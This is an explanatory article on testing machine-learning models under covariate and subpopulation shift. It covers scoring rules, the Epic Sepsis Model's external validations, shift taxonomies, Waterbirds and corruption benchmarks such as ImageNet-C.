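# Testing model reliability under covariate shift and subpopulation shift

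## Why a reliable model must stay accurate when the data change

Testing under distribution shift measures how well a trained model performs when the data it receives in use differ from the data it was trained on. The inputs may differ (a new camera, another hospital, an unfamiliar dialect), or the same groups of inputs may appear in new proportions. Developers most often report accuracy on held-out data from the original collection, which doesn't show the effect of either change.

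### What a held-out score guarantees

A classifier is a model that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. To build one, developers collect examples whose correct labels they know and split them at random into a training set and a test set. They fit the model to the training set, then use the test set to measure how often the model is right on examples not used for training. Because the split is random, both sets come from the same distribution, meaning the frequencies with which inputs and labels occur together in some setting. Statisticians call such examples independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. Anyone who uses the test score to predict how accurate the model will be in use also assumes that the data in use (the target distribution) match the data behind the training set (the source distribution).

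If that assumption holds and the developers did not use the test set to choose among models, test accuracy is an unbiased estimate of accuracy on future data, with a standard error of √(a(1 − a)/n) for accuracy a and n test examples. At 91.5% accuracy on 10,000 images, the standard error is 0.28 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 91.0% to 92.0%. The formula does not depend on how the model works, so it applies to a neural network as well as to a simple regression.

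A confidence interval computed from source test images does not measure accuracy on the target distribution. Ten times as many images from the same source would narrow the interval, but it would still estimate accuracy on the source distribution. This matters because the data that models face in real settings rarely match the training distribution, as Tran and Lakshminarayanan (2022) observe in *Towards Reliability in Deep Learning Systems*. They do not count how often the two differ, and for any particular model this has to be measured.

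Suppose a classifier is 95% accurate on daylight images and 60% accurate on night images. If a fraction w of the images are daylight, its overall accuracy is

0.95w + 0.60(1 − w) = 0.60 + 0.35w.

The model scores 91.5% on a 90/10 mix of daylight and night images, 77.5% on a 50/50 mix, and 63.5% on a 10/90 mix. Its parameters are the same in all three cases, and it gives any particular image the same label each time. A developer who tested on the 90/10 mix and reported 91.5% was right about that test set, but the figure is 28 points too high for a customer whose images are 90% night.

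The example simplifies the problem by holding the two component accuracies fixed, so anyone who knows them and the new mix can calculate the new score. Fog or a cheaper sensor could push accuracy on night images below 60%, and finding the new score would then require new measurements.

### What "reliable" means

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), takes its definition of reliability from an international standard, ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022. Reliability is the "ability of an item to perform as required, without failure", over a stated period and "under given conditions". The framework, which NIST is now revising, defines robustness, or generalizability, separately, as a system's ability "to maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances".

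Whether a failure counts against a model's reliability in the engineering sense depends on the conditions in its specification. If the image classifier is specified for "daylight only", its failures at night count against its robustness but not its reliability. A score on a 90/10 test set is weak evidence that the classifier meets a specification of "outdoor cameras at any hour". NIST therefore asks for accuracy figures to come with clearly defined, realistic test sets that represent the conditions of expected use, and mentions separate results for different segments of the data as an option.

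Machine-learning researchers have since drawn the term more widely. Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *PLEX*, a study from Google and the University of Oxford, borrow it from reliability engineering but define it as the ability of a model to work consistently across real-world settings. The variety of circumstances that NIST files under robustness thus becomes part of reliability itself. They divide the property into three areas:

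- uncertainty, i.e. whether the model's stated confidence shows when to trust it;
- robust generalisation, i.e. whether its predictions stay good on new data from the same distribution and from others;
- adaptation, i.e. how quickly it learns from a few new examples.

A reliable model has to do well in all of these at once, without special adjustment for any single task.

Tran and colleagues turn the areas into 10 types of task over 40 datasets, 14 for fitting models and 26 for testing them on shifted data. Three of the task types test robust generalisation: ordinary in-distribution accuracy, covariate shift (new inputs, same correct labels) and subpopulation shift (a new mix of groups). If a model learned from photographs of dogs, testing it on drawings of dogs involves covariate shift, and testing it only on terriers involves subpopulation shift. Of the 26 shifted datasets, 12 test covariate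 shift and only 5 test subpopulation shift. None of those 5 is for ImageNet, the large collection of labelled web photographs that provides much of the field's evidence.

The results give some reason for testing confidence and accuracy together. In one task, models must detect diabetic eye disease in retina scans from a different patient population and different equipment. A clinic might let the model handle the scans on which it is confident and send the rest to a doctor. Accuracy on the model's remaining scans should then rise as more of the doubtful ones go to the doctor, and on the familiar population it did. On the new population, where the clinic would want this safeguard, Tran and colleagues found that every model's accuracy stopped rising steadily beyond a certain point, because the models were underconfident about correct answers and overconfident about mistakes.

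The summary score for Plex calls for more caution because it is a normalised average of 139 metrics for vision and 54 for language. A model could improve on adaptation, get worse on subpopulation shift, and end up with the same score. Averaging over metrics can hide such a loss, just as averaging over images hides the night images in the 91.5% figure. The Plex models, with at most about a billion parameters, are also small by 2026 standards, although the division into tasks does not depend on them.

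### The basic scores

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct, so a model that gets 9 out of 10 right is 90% accurate. It doesn't measure how confident the model was, although most classifiers output a probability for each label.

Log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label, averaged over examples. Zero is perfect and lower is worse. A model that gave the correct label 0.9 scores −0.105 on that example, and one that gave it 0.1 scores −2.303. (Many papers drop the minus sign and report negative log-likelihood, so that lower is better.)

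The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded 1 or 0. A forecast of 0.9 receives a penalty of 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. Both log-likelihood and the Brier score are proper scoring rules, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability.

Calibration error measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. The usual version, expected calibration error, groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps across bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each. If a model makes 100 predictions at 80% confidence and 70 are correct, the error is 10 percentage points.

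The same shift can affect these scores quite differently. Suppose the classifier chooses between two labels and gives every answer 95% confidence, and in daylight exactly 95% of its answers are correct.

| Daylight/night mix | Accuracy | Log-likelihood | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100/0 | 95.0% | −0.199 | 0.048 | 0 points |
| 90/10 | 91.5% | −0.302 | 0.079 | 3.5 points |
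| 50/50 | 77.5% | −0.714 | 0.205 | 17.5 points |
| 10/90 | 63.5% | −1.126 | 0.331 | 31.5 points |

An uninformed forecast that gives each label a probability of 0.5 has a log-likelihood of −0.693 and a Brier score of 0.25. At the 50/50 mix, the classifier is still right more than three-quarters of the time and has a better Brier score than this forecast, but its log-likelihood is already worse because log-likelihood penalizes confident errors so heavily. The model would seem mediocre to someone who uses only its labels, but would cause serious problems for someone who uses its probabilities to make further decisions.

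When one label is rare, a model can score well on both accuracy and calibration error without ever detecting it. In one collection of Wikipedia comments that Tran and colleagues use, about 10% are toxic. A model that gives every comment a 10% chance of being toxic is about 90% accurate and perfectly calibrated, but it finds no toxic comments. For such problems, evaluators often add the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. They also report positive predictive value, the share of positive predictions that are correct.

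### A deployed failure: the Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis, a severe inflammatory response to infection that damages organs, is a rare label that is dangerous to miss. Epic Systems, a large US vendor of electronic health records, sold hospitals a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. According to Healthcare Innovation, a trade publication, Epic had developed the model on data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

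In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations in 2018 and 2019 at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's medical centre. Its AUROC was 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations, and at the alert threshold studied, the model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%). It raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients, and about one alert in eight was correct.

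Epic disputed the study, arguing in a statement carried by Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses better because it would reduce false positives. Raising the threshold would do that, but it would also make the model miss even more cases. The AUROC of 0.63 would not change, because AUROC does not depend on the threshold.

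Both the patients and the labels changed between Epic's evaluation and the University of Michigan's, and the published figures do not separate the two effects on accuracy. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the University of Michigan, explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US public health authorities and discarded scores that came after clinicians had already acted. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, did not think Epic's analysis was wrong; the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently.

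In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a newer version of the model, trained on local data, on 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham hospitals. With the same patients and the same scores, AUROC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three established definitions of sepsis was used for the labels. This nine-point spread equals a large part of the 13 to 20 point gap between Epic's range and the Michigan result, though it comes from a different version of the model.

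The COVID-19 pandemic was closer to the daylight and night example, because hospitals cancelled elective surgery and the patients who remained were sicker on average. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) found that the share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. Total alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020. The researchers did not measure accuracy, so some of the additional alerts may well have been correct.

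Epic released a second version in 2022 that uses a different type of model, an ensemble of decision trees, and that hospitals can tune on their own records. The 2021 result therefore no longer applies to the current product, although more than 100 organisations were still running the original in August 2025. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The new version did better at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

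The model scored lowest at the two sites that consisted of a single tertiary centre, a hospital that takes the most complex cases. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert threshold at 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients than it expected. Even at the 60% setting, only 13% to 26% of the encounters that triggered an alert involved sepsis. All four health systems had tuned the model locally beforehand, so it remains unclear how well an untuned version would work at a new site.

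In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested that untuned version on 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals around Boston. With one score per hospitalisation, the AUROC was 0.86, well within the range of the tuned sites. It was 0.75 for patients over 69, the age group in which sepsis was most common. When they instead scored each hourly prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and the share of correct alerts fell from 14.5% to 4%. They argue that the usual method overstates the model's performance. For patients with sepsis, it keeps only the highest score in the eight hours before onset and discards earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis tend to go home within hours, which leaves little time for a false alarm. The locally trained model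 at Mass General Brigham had an AUROC of 0.84 over the same eight-hour horizon. Local training may explain the difference, but the two teams scored their predictions differently, and neither ran both versions on the same patients.

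## Deciding which kind of shift to test for

Both the patients and the definition of sepsis changed between Epic's evaluation of its sepsis model and the University of Michigan's. Anyone designing a test has to distinguish these two changes. If only the patients change, the old labelled records still show which label a given patient should have, so the tester can reuse them. If the definition changes, some of the old labels are wrong under the new definition, so the tester needs new ones.

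### Covariate, conditional and label shift

Let x stand for the input (an image, a patient's record) and y for its label. The joint distribution, meaning how often each pair of x and y occurs, splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x).

Here p(x) is the frequency of each input, and p(y | x) is the probability of each label given that input. A shift can change either factor or both.

Under covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y | x) stays the same. The name, from the statisticians' word for a model's inputs, goes back to Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. In the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, Storkey (2009) gives the example of a model that predicts a person's risk of lung cancer in five years from recent smoking habits. If a public smoking ban leads many people to smoke less,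 p(x) changes, but the risk for a person with given habits does not. A correct model of p(y | x) therefore needs no revision. (Storkey sets aside passive smoking, which a real ban would also reduce.)

Accuracy can still fall under covariate shift, for two reasons. First, the model may be wrong about inputs that were rare in the training data. For example, a straight line fitted to curved data can be close where most of the training data lay and far off elsewhere. Second, the new inputs may be harder for any model to predict. If p(y = 1 | x) is 0.99 for one kind of patient and 0.6 for another, even the best possible model is right 99% of the time on the first kind and 60% on the second, so its overall accuracy drops as the second kind becomes more common.

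Under conditional shift, p(y | x) changes, so the same input now tends to have a different label. The Mass General Brigham results showed conditional shift alone, because only the definition of sepsis differed between them.

Label shift is defined using the other way of splitting the joint distribution, p(x, y) = p(y) p(x | y). The frequency of each label changes, while the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same. Storkey calls this prior probability shift and uses spam filtering as his example. Suppose the word "prize" appears in 60% of spam and 5% of legitimate email. If half of all email is spam, a message containing the word is spam with probability 0.30/(0.30 + 0.025), or 92%. If only 10% is spam, the probability is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.045), or 57%. The change in p(y) has changed p(y | x) even though p(x | y) is the same, so label shift usually brings a conditional shift with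 it. This conditional shift is easy to correct if the new p(y) is known, because it can replace the old one in Bayes' rule.

Which description fits depends largely on whether x causes y or y causes x. Smoking habits affect later cancer, so a change in habits leaves p(y | x) unchanged. A disease produces its symptoms, so when the disease becomes more common, p(x | y) is more likely than p(y | x) to stay fixed. Storkey warns that a model of p(y | x) can work well for years in a stable setting without being a model of the causal process, and that its good record is then no evidence that it will keep working well after a shift.

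Source data also cannot confirm that a shift is covariate shift when the source contains no inputs of the new kind. Tran and colleagues count a move from photographs of dogs to drawings of dogs as covariate shift, which requires p(y | x) to stay the same. If the source has no drawings, this assumption rests on people's judgement that a drawing of a dog should have the label "dog". That judgement is safe enough here, but someone would have to check the assumption for scans from a new medical device.

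### Subpopulation shift as a new mixture

Subpopulation shift concerns groups of examples. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, write the source and the target as mixtures of the same groups with different weights:

p_source = Σ α_g p_g and p_target = Σ β_g p_g.

Each p_g is the joint distribution of inputs and labels within group g, and it is the same in both formulas. Only the weights α and β differ, and each set adds up to 1. Storkey's chapter lists changes in the strength of contributing components under an older name, source component shift.

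A group may be defined by an attribute, a label or both. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs in which the task is to recognise blond hair and the usual attribute is gender. *Mind the GAP* (Rudner, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the proportions as 44% women who are not blond, 14% blond women, 41% men who are not blond and 1% blond men. Moving from these proportions to a target with 25% of each group would be a subpopulation shift.

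Each p_g is fixed, so the model's accuracy a_g in each group is also fixed, and its accuracy on the target is Σ β_g a_g. Suppose a model is 98% accurate on the three larger CelebA groups and 40% accurate on blond men. It scores 97.4% on the source mix, 83.5% on the equal mix and 40% on a target made up entirely of blond men. No mix of these four groups can bring it below 40%, because a weighted average is never lower than the lowest value being averaged. Yang and colleagues can therefore replace the goal of doing well under the worst possible β with the simpler goal of doing well on the worst group, as long as the target contains only the listed groups.

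Researchers use the term "subpopulation shift" in three ways, and results obtained under one meaning need not carry over to another.

- For Yang and colleagues, it means changed proportions. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of shifts from real applications, use it more strictly and require every group in the test data to appear in training as well.
- For Tran and colleagues, it means a target that is only part of the training distribution, as in their terrier example. This is an extreme change of proportions, in which β is zero for most groups. They go on to speak of unseen subpopulations too, which their definition would exclude.
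- Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020), in *BREEDS*, study groups that are entirely absent from training. Their example is a model that must recognise Dalmatians as dogs after learning "dog" from poodles and terriers. For Dalmatians, α is zero and β is not.

Koh and colleagues call the case where groups are absent from training domain generalisation, and their examples include training on tissue slides from some hospitals and testing on slides from another. They acknowledge that the boundary is blurred, since a group may be present in training but extremely rare. One of their datasets, of satellite images, is a hybrid because the test images come from later years than the training images but from the same regions.

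If the group proportions have changed but every group appears in the source test set, the tester can measure each a_g there and calculate the accuracy for any new mix of those groups, provided the small groups contain enough examples. If a group has no source examples, its a_g is unknown and can't be calculated from the results for other groups.

### When a new mix of groups is also a covariate shift

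Covariate shift and subpopulation shift are not alternatives. One describes which factor of the joint distribution changes, the other describes a change in the weights of groups, and the same event can fit both descriptions. To see when it does, write the label probabilities for the whole population as an average over groups:

p(y | x) = Σ p(g | x) p(y | x, g).

If the input determines the group, p(g | x) is 1 for one group and 0 for the others, regardless of the group weights. Reweighting the groups then changes p(x) but not p(y | x). Anyone can tell from an image whether it was taken in daylight or at night, so the change in the mix of daylight and night images was both a subpopulation shift and a covariate shift.

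The weights also drop out if p(y | x, g) is the same in every group, even when the group is hidden. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) use this condition to distinguish covariate shift from "outcome shift" in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. They write A for the group and say that groups differ by covariate shift when P(Y | X) = P(Y | X, A), and by outcome shift when the relationship between inputs and outcomes varies between groups.

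A small example shows what happens when neither condition holds. Suppose x = 1 is equally common in groups A and B, the model can't see the group, and p(y = 1 | x = 1) is 0.9 in A and 0.3 in B. With 90% of the population in A, the pooled value is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84.

With a 50/50 mix of the two groups, p(y = 1 | x = 1) is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60. This subpopulation shift is a conditional shift because p(y | x) has changed for the population, although nothing has changed within either group. A model that predicts y = 1 whenever x = 1 drops from 84% to 60% accuracy on those inputs. With a 10/90 mix, p(y = 1 | x = 1) would be 0.36, and y = 0 would be the better prediction.

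Because x = 1 is just as common after the shift as before, a tester who compared only unlabelled inputs would find no difference between source and target and would still expect 84%.

If x = 1 is more common in one group, the inputs do change, but they can mislead the tester about what kind of change it is. Suppose x = 1 occurs in 20% of A and 60% of B. As the mix moves from 90/10 to 50/50, the overall frequency of x = 1 rises from 24% to 40%, which looks like an ordinary covariate shift. On the source, three-quarters of the cases with x = 1 come from A, so p(y = 1 | x = 1) is 0.75. To find the target value, Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, derive the formula

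p_target(y | x) ∝ Σ p(y | x, g) p_source(g | x) β_g/α_g.

For y = 1, group A contributes 0.9 × 0.75 × 0.5/0.9 = 0.375 and group B contributes 0.3 × 0.25 × 0.5/0.1 = 0.375, for a total of 0.75. The corresponding total for y = 0 is 0.917. The probability of y = 1 is therefore 0.75/(0.75 + 0.917) = 0.45. Assuming covariate shift would have given a probability of 0.75.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues consider two hospitals that may serve the same kinds of patients in different proportions. The groups of patients may differ in social circumstances that affect both their records and their outcomes but are not recorded. Neither p(y | x) nor p(x | y) is then the same at both hospitals, so corrections for covariate shift and for label shift both fail. They prove that the right predictor for the new hospital can be worked out from its unlabelled records if the old hospital's data contain two further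 variables. One is a noisy indicator of the hidden group, such as the region where a patient lives. The other is an intermediate description that links inputs to labels within each group, such as a doctor's summary. The proof also assumes that every group at the new hospital existed at the old one and that nothing within the groups has changed. A tester would have to argue for these assumptions separately.

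Pfohl and colleagues' condition provides a simple check when the source data record the group. If P(Y | X) = P(Y | X, A), telling an ideal model which group a case belongs to does not improve its predictions. A clear improvement is therefore a reason to suspect that a new mix of groups will change p(y | x). The check isn't conclusive, because a real model may use the group label to make up for its poor use of x. A gap in accuracy between groups isn't conclusive either. Pfohl and colleagues show that even the best possible model generally has unequal accuracy across groups under plain covariate shift, since the harder inputs may be concentrated in one of them.

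### Waterbirds and the choice of x

Waterbirds is an artificial dataset that combines photographs of birds with land or water backgrounds, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Its shift is mostly not a conditional shift, although it looks like one. In training, most birds appear against their usual background. Of the 4,795 training images, Yang and colleagues count 73.0% in the largest of the four combinations of bird and background and only 56 images, or 1.2%, in the smallest. The test then measures how well the model does when bird and background don't match.

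Suppose 95% of the birds on water are waterbirds in the source and 50% are in the target. Then p(y | background) differs drastically between the two. But the input is the whole image, including the bird, and the background doesn't change what kind of bird it is. If the bird is clearly visible, p(y | whole image) is the same in source and target, so the shift is a covariate shift in which unusual combinations of bird and background have become more common. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) likewise distinguishes the bird's form, whose relation to the label is stable, from the background, whose relation to the label varies across subpopulations.

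A model that relies on the background goes from 95% to 50% accuracy on the water images, whereas one that relies on the bird's shape loses no accuracy. So the data don't force the model to fail. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) makes this argument for all tasks where a stable feature determines the label. Given that feature, the label is independent of the shortcut, so the best predictor for the training distribution ignores the shortcut. Standard training can still produce a model that depends on the shortcut, which the paper attributes to how that training works.

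The argument fails when the bird is hard to recognize. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) describes a rare case in which people labeling images of blurred objects may rely on the background. If a bird is blurred beyond recognition, the background is the only evidence left, so p(y | x) falls from 0.95 to 0.50 along with p(y | background), and the shift on those images is conditional. A tester can roughly estimate how many images are like this by asking people to label the birds with the backgrounds masked.

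The test set has to contain images in which the bird and the background predict different labels. In the source data both features predict the same label, so a high score there doesn't show which one a model relies on. *Active Learning of Robust Models* points out that unlabelled images can't separate the two features either. More source data may not help, because according to *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), recovering the stable features is statistically impossible when the training environments are too alike.

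### Four types of subpopulation shift

To say more about what changes in a case like Waterbirds, Yang and colleagues treat each input as a combination of core features, x_core, which carry the label (the bird), and attributes, a, which do not (the background). Bayes' rule then gives

p(y | x) = [p(x_core | y)/p(x_core)] × [p(a | y, x_core)/p(a | x_core)] × p(y).

They assume that the first factor is the same in source and target. The second measures how much additional evidence the attribute gives for the label, and the third is how common the label is. They derive four basic types of shift from the second and third factors.

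- In a spurious correlation, an attribute goes with a label in the source and not in the target: p_source(a | y, x_core) ≫ p_source(a | x_core), while the two are equal in the target. Waterbirds is the standard example.
- In attribute imbalance, one attribute value is much more common than another: p_source(a | y, x_core) ≫ p_source(a′ | y, x_core), with equality in the target. Their example in text is MultiNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the attribute is the presence of negation words such as "no" and "never". The largest group makes up 32.7% of the training set and the smallest 0.7%.
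- In class imbalance, one label is much more common than another: p_source(y) ≫ p_source(y′), with equality in the target. In MIMICNotes, which asks for a prediction of death from clinical notes, the smallest group makes up 4.2% of the training notes.
- In attribute generalisation, some attribute values never occur in the source: p_source(a | y, x_core) = 0 and p_target(a | y, x_core) > 0. Living17, one of the BREEDS tasks, requires a model to recognise broad classes such as "bear" from kinds of bear that it did not see in training.

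A dataset may have several types of shift at once. Yang and colleagues find the same three types in Waterbirds and in CXRMultisite, a chest X-ray dataset in which one group has 88.5% of the training images and another has 0.2%.

If x_core determines the label completely, adding y to it adds no information, so p(a | y, x_core) equals p(a | x_core) and the inequality for spurious correlation can't hold. The inequality applies when the core features leave some doubt about the label, either because the image is unclear or because the model has learned to extract them only partly. When the bird is clearly visible, it can therefore describe the features the model extracts, but not the images themselves. The equalities on the target side are a convention of benchmarks. Hospitals have fewer deaths than survivals, so a test set with equal classes shows whether a model neglects the rarer label, but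 its overall score doesn't predict performance on the ward. Predicting that requires the actual β.

### Omitted variables in text

There are many ways to mistake a conditional shift for a covariate shift in language data. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) distinguish two of them in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*. Some relevant facts are not in the text, such as who wrote or labelled it. Others are in the text, and a human reader would notice them, but they are lost when the model converts the text into a list of numbers, called its representation.

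The usual covariate shift assumption, that labels depend on the inputs in the same way in source and target, may well hold given both the text X and the relevant facts outside it, Z. But methods that correct for shift use only a representation of the text, h(X), and the assumption may fail given h(X) alone. Z then plays the same role as the hidden group in the example with A and B. One of Lin and colleagues' datasets, EmoBank, contains sentences that annotators rated from negative to positive. The source consists of sentences that their writers meant positively, and the target of sentences that their writers meant negatively. Z here is the writer's intention, which the words don't fully reveal.

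Lin and colleagues call the resulting error in the estimated performance omitted variable bias, and they bound it:

|bias| ≤ ρ C_Y C_D σ ν.

The tester can compute σ and ν from the data; σ is larger when h(X) predicts the model's losses poorly, and ν is larger when source and target differ more in h(X). The others depend on the missing variables, so the tester has to assume values for them. C_Y is how much those variables would add to the prediction of the losses, C_D is how much they would add to telling source from target, and ρ is how strongly these two contributions are correlated. If C_Y or C_D is zero, so is the bias. An omitted variable therefore causes bias only if it affects the outcome and also differs between source and target, as group membership did in the example with A and B.

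Their main test uses MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, as the source. The targets are two altered versions of MATH, one that changes surface details such as the numbers and one that changes the logic of the solution. They tested GPT-4.1, whose training data they expected to include MATH. They estimated its performance on the altered problems with a standard correction for observable shift and compared the estimate with its true performance. The estimate was too high for both versions, and the gap was larger where the logic had changed.

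The full wording of a maths problem determines its correct answer, so this is a covariate shift in the text itself, as Waterbirds is in the whole image. It becomes a conditional shift when the representation fails to distinguish an original problem from an altered one with a different solution. Lin and colleagues found signs of this in three older language models, whose representations of MATH and the version with altered logic were almost indistinguishable, with ν² close to 1, its value for identical distributions. GPT-4.1's own representation separated them much better and left the smallest role for omitted variables. A check for shift that uses a weak representation can therefore show almost perfect overlap between two sets of problems that need different reasoning.

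Omitted variables matter much more in some shifts than in others. When Lin and colleagues trained models to allow for them, performance on the target was best when the assumed strength of these variables (the product ρ C_Y C_D) was about 0.8 for EmoBank, but only 0.06 for a shift in hate-speech data from Reddit to Gab, another social media site. They suggest that the low figure may arise because the text already shows most of what differs between the sites, or because the sites don't differ much, since the Reddit comments came from forums whose users were expected to resemble Gab's. For both datasets, they needed labels from the target to find the best value. Without such labels, the bound gives a range that depends on the tester's assumptions.

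### From the shift to the test

A tester can choose a test by answering three questions in order.

1. What changed? New equipment, places or users suggest a change in p(x), while a new labelling rule or diagnostic standard changes p(y | x). It also matters how the source data were collected. Storkey notes that if the chance of including an example depends only on x, the result is a covariate shift, but if it also depends on y, the sample is biased in a way that reweighting the inputs won't repair. To measure drivers' average speed from the side of a motorway is to select on y, because fast cars pass the spot more often.
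2. If the mix of groups changed, does the input reveal the group, or does some other record? A group recorded alongside the input is enough for measuring accuracy group by group, even if the model never sees it. If nothing reveals the group, the tester should allow for a conditional shift.
3. Is there overlap, so that every kind of input in the target also occurs in the source? A group with a handful of source examples satisfies the condition on paper, but the estimate for it will be too noisy to use.

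| What changed | Further condition | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Overlap holds | Labelled sample from the target, or source test data reweighted to resemble it |
| Inputs | Overlap fails | New labelled examples of the missing inputs |
| Mix of groups | Groups known, all present in the source | Accuracy in each group, combined using the target's proportions, plus worst-group accuracy |
| Mix of groups | Some groups absent from the source | New labelled examples from those groups |
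| Mix of groups | Groups hidden | Labelled random sample from the target |
| Link between inputs and labels | Any | New labels from the target |

The answers to the first question are partly guesswork, because the tester can't tell from unlabelled inputs whether p(y | x) has changed. Even a modest number of labels from the target helps, because the tester can then compare how often each label occurs among source and target cases with similar inputs.

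Two rows of this table would have applied to the Epic Sepsis Model during the COVID-19 pandemic. Hospitals cancelled elective surgeries, which changed their mix of patients. Since admission records show who came in for surgery, a hospital could have used its old data to measure the model's accuracy separately for surgical and other patients. But Epic's development data predated COVID-19, so a hospital could have learned the model's accuracy on COVID-19 patients only by labelling new cases.

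## Building a test set for covariate shift

The best test of a model under covariate shift is a labelled random sample from the setting where people will use it. Researchers who study robustness in general have no single setting in mind, and developers often need results before deployment. Both therefore build test sets by changing the inputs. The difficulty is changing an input without changing its correct label.

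### Computed corruptions

The easiest method is to corrupt labelled test images with software. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) did this to ImageNet's validation images in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* and called the result ImageNet-C. It has 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. The underlying photographs and their labels stay the same, so any difference between a model's clean and corrupted scores comes from the corruption.

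Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, a neural network from 2012. For corruption c, with E the error rate at severity s, the corruption error of a model f is

CE(f, c) = Σ E(f, s, c) / Σ E(AlexNet, s, c),

with both sums running over the five severities. The average over the 15 types, in percent, is the mean corruption error (mCE). AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a deeper network from 2015, scored 76.7. This is not an error rate: it means that ResNet-50 made about 77% as many errors as AlexNet, averaged over the types. On clean images it made only 55% as many (23.9% against 43.5%), so much of its advantage disappeared on damaged ones.

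A second score, relative mCE, compares how much a model's error rises from clean to corrupted images with how much AlexNet's rises. AlexNet scores 100 on both measures, and lower is better. Suppose that under some corruption ResNet-50's error is 60% and AlexNet's is 78%. ResNet-50's corruption error is then 77, better than AlexNet's. But ResNet-50's error has risen by 36.1 points and AlexNet's by 34.5, so ResNet-50's relative score is 105, slightly worse than AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that progress from AlexNet to ResNet had brought almost no improvement on the relative score.

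The benchmark's 15 corruptions are meant to represent damage that nobody anticipated, so training on them defeats its purpose. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage this and ask researchers who do it to say so. They cite earlier work in which training a model on one type of blur did not make it robust to other types.

### Why one severity level misleads

The mCE adds up errors over five severities, which can hide large differences between models. Suppose model A has error rates of 30, 35, 40, 45 and 50% at the five levels, and model B has 20, 25, 30, 50 and 75%. Both average 40%, so they get the same corruption error. If 80% of the images in deployment have the mildest corruption and 20% the strongest, A's error is 34% and B's is 31%. If the two severities are equally common, A's error is 40% and B's is 47.5%. A tester who knows roughly how often each severity occurs can weight the levels accordingly.

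Testing at a single level is worse, because accuracy at that level may say little about accuracy at the next. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, added ten levels of random noise to MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. They trained networks on clean images and the mildest noise, using standard training and more than 20 methods meant to improve robustness. For each method, they picked the three best models at noise level 4 and followed them upwards. Three of the results for ResNet-50 were:

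| Training method | Accuracy at level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.4% | 84.0% | 54.8% |
| Spectral decoupling (penalises large outputs) | 97.8% | 92.4% | 76.5% |
| Mixup (trains on blends of two images) | 85.4% | 49.2% | 26.6% |

Testing only at level 4 would have missed most of the differences between the models. Standard training and spectral decoupling are practically tied at that level but more than 20 points apart at level 6, although the three standard models also have a spread of 14.6 points there. Although mixup looks like a poor choice in this comparison, it was far ahead of standard training in a small four-layer network, with 69.2% against 26.5% at level 6.

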